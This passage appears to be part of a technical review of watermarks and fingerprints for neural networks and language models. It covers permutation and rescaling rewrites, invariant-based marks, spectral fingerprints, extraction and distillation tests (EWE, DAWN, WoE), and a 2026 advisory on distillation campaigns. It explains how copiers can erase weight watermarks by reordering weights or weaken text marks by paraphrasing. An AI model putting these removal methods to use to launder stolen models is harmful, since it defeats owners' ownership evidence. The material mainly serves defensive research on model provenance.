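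A transformer can be rewritten in many ways without changing its behaviour. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including reordering the neurons in feed-forward layers, the attention heads or the columns of the embedding table. Each requires matching changes in the connected layers. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such reorderings can affect all the weights in a language model.

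Attention allows another kind of rewrite. It scores each pair of tokens using a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ (unrelated to a watermark key), and only their product affects the score. For any matrix $P$ that has an inverse,

$$(W_Q P)\,(P^{-1} W_K^\top) = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, just as 6 × 2 and 12 × 1 both equal 12. Many models, including LLaMA, encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, which restricts the choice of $P$ but still leaves many possibilities.

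Recent language-model watermarks have had little testing against rewrites that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Dai and colleagues considered five attacks on SEAL, none of them such a rewrite. Ding and colleagues read their watermark from one layer's activations along fixed secret directions. Reordering the model's embedding columns would reorder those activations, so they would no longer line up with the directions. The paper's robustness tests don't include this change.

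Fernandez and colleagues used the rewrites to carry a watermark. Each customer receives a copy that gives the same answers but has its own arrangement of weights. At two places in each block, they encode one byte of the message by choosing one of 256 arrangements, so a model with 7 billion weights carries 64 bytes. The owner reads a byte by finding which arrangement of the original weights fits the copy best. Adding the mark takes 3.5 seconds, and every byte survived both fine-tuning and pruning half the weights.

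A customer who knows the method can permanently erase this mark by rearranging the weights again, because the message is stored only in their arrangement. The owner could still show that the copy was unauthorised, but not whose copy it was. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges this weakness.

### Reading quantities that the rewrites leave alone

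A verifier can avoid the problem by reading a quantity that these rewrites don't change. In the two-neuron network, the verifier can multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add the results. The original gives 5 × (2, −1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (12, 1), and so do the swapped and rescaled versions. Adding a group of neurons that share the same incoming weights, and whose outgoing weights sum to zero, doesn't change this total either.

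*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* applies the idea to transformers. It calculates a matrix $A$ from the query-key product and picks 50 places in the embedding table. At each place, it adjusts a small group of rows, $M$, so that after a secret shuffle of their entries

$$A M^\top \approx 0$$

To check a suspect model, the verifier recalculates $A$ and compares the result under the secret shuffle with results under random ones. A place counts as a match if the secret shuffle ranks in the best 20%, and the test requires 30 matches out of 50. A wrong key would pass by chance about seven times in ten billion. After fine-tuning, roughly 80% of the places still matched in most cases, and about 70% did in Gemma 2B. In the single-user version, the mark lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 68.27% to 68.25% at worst.

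The paper lists the scheme as resistant to reordering, rescaling and multiplication by invertible matrices, but its robustness experiments cover only pruning, quantization, fine-tuning and averaging of customers' copies. Half of the mark is in ordinary embedding rows, whose entries a thief can reorder. The verifier has to restore their order by comparing them with the original embedding table, so this scheme needs the owner's copy too.

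Fingerprints make fuller use of quantities that such a rewrite leaves unchanged. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents GhostSpec, which uses the singular values of two attention products, including the query-key product. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and reordering rows or columns doesn't change them. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1 in either row order. *SELF* (2025) also builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues in the attention layers.

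Wang and colleagues compared GhostSpec with a direct comparison of weights on rewritten copies of Llama 2 7B.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Direct comparison of weights | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copy | 0.597 | 0.976 |
| Reordered copy | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OPT 6.7B, unrelated | 0.000 | 0.503 |

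GhostSpec handles the rewrites much better, but its result for OPT, in the last row, is borderline. OPT scores almost exactly 0.5, the score's designed boundary between related and unrelated models.

A quantity that survives every rewrite can still be poor evidence if unrelated models have similar values. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured how similarly seven unrelated language models represent the same texts, using a score that ignores the order of the activations. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although under one existing fingerprint only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. A watermark has an advantage because its owner chooses a random message that an unrelated model is unlikely to match.

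### Position or parameters?

Such rewrites can hide a watermark mainly because the verifier reads the weights by position. Jiang and colleagues could still match every channel to the owner's copy, so the rewrites had not destroyed the information in the weights. MeMark likewise became readable again once its designers had put the neurons back in order. Marks stored only in the order or scale of the weights, such as Fernandez and colleagues', are the exception.

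For convolutional networks, an owner who keeps the source model has a tested way to recover the mark after these rewrites. For transformers, the principle is sound but there is less evidence. The watermark built on a matrix product that the rewrites leave unchanged still needs the original embedding table, and no published tests measure how well it resists the rewrites it was designed for. Until someone runs those tests, the owner of a language model should keep an exact copy of every version released, including each customer's, and not assume that the watermark key alone will be enough.

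## Does the watermark carry over when a model is copied through its outputs?

Model extraction copies a model without access to its weights, unlike fine-tuning, pruning and rewriting, which all start from them. The copier sends inputs to the source model, records its answers and trains a new network to reproduce them. A watermark can reach the copy only if it affects answers that the copier collects.

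Copying a language model through its outputs is usually called distillation. It is often legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. An owner can make copying harder by rounding the output probabilities or returning only the top answer, but this also gives honest customers less information.

### What the copier's training can pass on

Suppose the copier has collected answers to a set of inputs $Q$. Training then adjusts the copy's weights $\phi$ to lower

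$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} \ell\big(g_\phi(x),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the source model's answer, $g_\phi(x)$ is the copy's answer and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. The source model's weights $\theta$ affect this sum only through the answers. Two source models with the same answers and different messages in their weights would produce the same copy, so a parameter watermark has no way in. An architecture watermark is lost too, since the copier chooses the new network's layout.

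The copier doesn't know the triggers and is very unlikely to send them, so the copy is very unlikely to be trained on the model's answers to them, even though those answers are outputs and could in principle be copied. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand.

Its inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. The owner also trains it to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. With $R(x)$ meaning "replace a negative number with zero", the marked network computes

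$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1$$

and answers 1 if $s$ is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. A copy trained on the answers to ordinary inputs computes $0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1$.

| Input | Source model's score and answer | Copy's score and answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7 | 0.30, so 1 | 0.33, so 1 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | −0.30, so 0 | −0.27, so 0 |
| 0.6, −1 (trigger) | 0.60, so 1 | −0.42, so 0 |

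The copy performs the task well but has lost the watermark. Jia and colleagues saw signs of the same separation between task and watermark in a network with 32 hidden neurons that reads handwritten digits. Ordinary digits and digits stamped with a white square activated different neurons, and the stamped ones activated fewer. Querying the model only with ordinary digits therefore reveals little about what the other neurons do.

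### Making triggers share features with ordinary data

A network can learn an ordinary trigger set as a rule separate from its main task. Jia and colleagues designed Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE) to prevent this. For example, the owner might stamp a small square on pictures of the digit 1 and label them "9". EWE makes the network represent the stamped 1s and real 9s in much the same way, so a copy that learns to recognise 9s from the source model's answers may also learn to respond to the stamp.

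The method needs a measure of how well separated the two groups of pictures are. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for picture $i$ in one layer, and $y_i$ records whether that picture is a trigger or a real 9, the measure is

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|a_i - a_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|a_i - a_k\|^2/T}}$$

The fraction compares a picture's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all the pictures. $T$ controls how quickly closeness falls with distance. Suppose $T$ is 1, and a trigger has one other trigger at a squared distance of 1 and one real 9 at a squared distance of 4. The fraction is 0.95, and the trigger contributes 0.05 to the average. If training moves the real 9 to a squared distance of 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the contribution rises to 0.69, so a higher $S$ means more overlap between the groups.

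The owner trains on several batches of ordinary data, then on one batch that mixes triggers with pictures of the target class. For the mixed batch, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classify}} - \kappa \sum_{\text{layers}} S$$

The minus sign rewards overlap, and $\kappa$ sets how much the overlap counts relative to getting the answers right.

To test EWE, Jia and colleagues had each source model label its own training data, then trained a copy on those labels. The copier knew the source model's architecture but not the trigger. The table shows how often triggers produced the chosen label, minus the rate for unmarked models. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Speech Commands contains recordings of single words.

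| Data | Ordinary triggers, source model | Ordinary triggers, copy | EWE, source model | EWE, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.8% | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Speech Commands | 98.7% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 75.6% | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

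On average, copies kept 38.4% of the watermark with EWE and 5.8% with ordinary triggers. EWE lowered the source model's accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average, and by 3.3 points in the worst case.

The first three rows are the most convincing. On the two CIFAR datasets, the ordinary triggers barely worked even before the model was copied, although Adi and colleagues had embedded theirs perfectly on the same data. Those rows are therefore weak evidence of what extraction removes. The EWE results also varied a lot between runs, by about 22 points either side of the average for Speech Commands.

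Jia and colleagues calculate that even at the 18.7% rate, an owner could claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. But a test at that confidence level would wrongly flag one unrelated model in 20, so a serious claim needs more queries. The owner can create these by stamping new pictures.

On the two datasets shown, pruning the copy until its trigger rate fell below 20% lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points. Changing the training method worked better for the copier in later tests by Lukas and colleagues, where EWE survived ordinary extraction but not transfer learning.

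More recent evidence on triggers is mixed. Some trigger sets survived extraction in tests by Ngo and colleagues (2025). PathMark, a 2026 scheme, sends triggered prompts through chosen experts. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) lists it as surviving theft of the weights but not distillation, because its signal appears only on trigger inputs.

### Turning the copier's own questions into triggers

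The copier never sends the owner's secret trigger inputs, but the owner can make triggers from the queries the copier does send. In *DAWN* (2019), the service deliberately returns wrong answers to a small share of queries and records them. A copier who trains on the answers learns the wrong ones too, and the recorded pairs become the trigger set. The service must either always or never alter the answer to a given input, because otherwise the copier could send the same picture twice and notice the difference.

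Copies learn these wrong answers very well. Li and colleagues reproduce results for copies of four image classifiers. When the copies were most accurate on ordinary pictures, they gave 92% to 99% of the recorded wrong answers. The 92% figure was for CIFAR-10, where the copy got 79% of ordinary test pictures right.

They also report results for an extraction attack called PRADA. A copy of a digit classifier matched all the recorded answers, but its ordinary accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 95% when the service altered nothing. A copy of a traffic-sign classifier matched 98.2% of the recorded answers, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at about 61%. The altered answers can therefore make a copy less accurate as well as mark it, though an owner can't count on the loss of accuracy.

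Honest customers get the same share of wrong answers as copiers. If the service altered one answer in 200, a customer who sent 10,000 pictures would get 50 deliberate errors and could not tell which ones they were. A classifier's accuracy would fall from 94% to about 93.5%. That drop may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it is hard to justify for reading medical scans.

A lower rate of wrong answers harms customers less but gives the owner fewer triggers. Lukas and colleagues needed about 5,000 images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a rate of one in 200 would produce only 25 wrong answers. These are still enough to identify the copy if it learns them, because an unrelated ten-class model would match 23 of 25 random labels with a probability of less than one in 10²⁰.

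DAWN protects only the service, so someone who steals the weights gets a model without a watermark. Deliberate errors also suit language models poorly, because customers may rely on a long reply in which one false statement spoils the rest.

### A bias in ordinary text

A text watermark can leave the reply correct and change only the model's choice among suitable words. The usual method favours a secret "green list" of tokens. Someone with the stolen weights can leave this bias out, but when someone copies a model through a paid interface, the owner still controls word choice, so every reply can carry the mark. Hopkins (2026), in *The Latest Anthropic Claude Models Contain AI Text Watermarks*, reports that a major commercial provider now marks its text. Whether a copy inherits such a mark depends on whether the bias is regular enough to learn.

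WoE, short for Watermarking of Experts, builds the bias into the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. A secret seed selects a quarter of the vocabulary as the green list and chooses one expert in each of three later layers. The owner then trains only those three experts. If $z$ is the list of scores that the unmarked model gives to possible next tokens, the training target is

$$q = \operatorname{softmax}(z + \delta g)$$

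where $g$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The target applies only at positions where the router selects a secret expert. Elsewhere, training keeps the model close to its original predictions. If the green tokens had a total probability of 0.25, a strength $\delta$ of 3, which the researchers used for five of their eight models, would give a target of 0.87.

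To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model and notes where the router selects a secret expert. The owner then counts how many of the tokens that follow those positions are green, and compares this count $H$ with what the unmarked model would produce:

$$Z = \frac{H - \sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the total probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at position $t$. Suppose a text has 100 such positions and $\mu_t$ is 0.25 at each. The expected number of green tokens is 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If 45 tokens are green, $Z$ is 4.6. The owner needs only the suspect's text, not access to its model or interface.

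Te Lintelo and colleagues set the detection threshold so that about 1% of unmarked texts would exceed it. They checked this rate separately for human writing and for text from the unmarked model, another model and a fine-tuned relative. Across eight models, they detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token marked texts. Scores on five standard tests fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and perplexity rose by 14%.

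### From a marked teacher to a student without experts

For the distillation test, te Lintelo and colleagues gave a marked model the openings of 40,000 web texts and had it write 512 tokens for each, or about 20 million tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an ordinary model with no experts, on this text and then scored the fine-tuned model's output.

| Marked model that wrote the training text | Student's texts detected | Texts detected from a student of the unmarked model |
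|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.1% | 1.3% |

The student learned to prefer green tokens in the contexts where the marked model's secret experts would have acted, even though it had no secret experts itself. Comparison with the students of the unmarked models is good evidence for this, because their training was the same apart from the watermark.

The researchers considered a thief who has already stolen the weights and trains a student model to disguise the theft. Because the student learned only from generated text, a student trained on the same text bought through an interface should carry much the same watermark, provided that the owner serves the marked model.

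The student's generated training text came entirely from the marked model, but a company building a commercial model would probably mix it with other data and could also paraphrase it first. Paraphrasing finished texts cut detection to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek, though te Lintelo and colleagues didn't try training a student on paraphrased text. They tested general web text and long answers to questions, so the results may not hold for code, where the choice of token is often forced.

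At 100 tokens, WoE detects only about half of marked texts, but an owner can combine several texts from the same service. The service's method of choosing tokens matters more, because the owner may not know it. When models without the watermark always chose their most likely token, up to 5.5% of their texts exceeded the threshold. The owner also has to keep the original unmarked weights private, since anyone with both versions could compare them and find the altered experts.

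Watermarks other than WoE may also survive distillation. Te Lintelo and colleagues list GaussMark and KGW-D, which trains a green-list bias into all of a model's weights, as surviving it, but their own test on a student model covers only WoE. OpenStamp also leaves a trace in ordinary text, but another network can learn that trace only if it is strong and consistent enough.

A detected watermark is evidence that a model learned from watermarked text, but it does not show how the developer got that text. People publish a lot of AI-generated writing, and some of it ends up in other developers' training data. Account records could help show whether a company queried the source model on a large scale.

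### The September 2026 advisory

Companies and governments now describe copying on that scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time.

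On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. For instance, they say that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

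SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes signs found in the accounts sending the requests, such as similar payment details, frequent switching between models and up to millions of queries on one topic. Neither its detailed account of the advisory nor the agencies' case against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI mentions a watermark as evidence. The account signs can show that someone harvested answers, and a watermark in the finished model would help show that those answers were used to train it.

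The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter replies to accounts they suspect, without telling the account holder, to make the replies less useful for training. The changes can be shallower reasoning, a different correct route to the answer or a different style. A model owner who used a secret key to choose between two correct routes could also hide one bit of information in each reply, much as EditMark does with its lists of numbers.

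SecureWorld warns that companies could mistake a legitimate heavy user for someone copying the model. A watermark that left every reply correct would harm that customer much less than deliberately weakened answers would, and the company could apply it to everyone without deciding whom to suspect.
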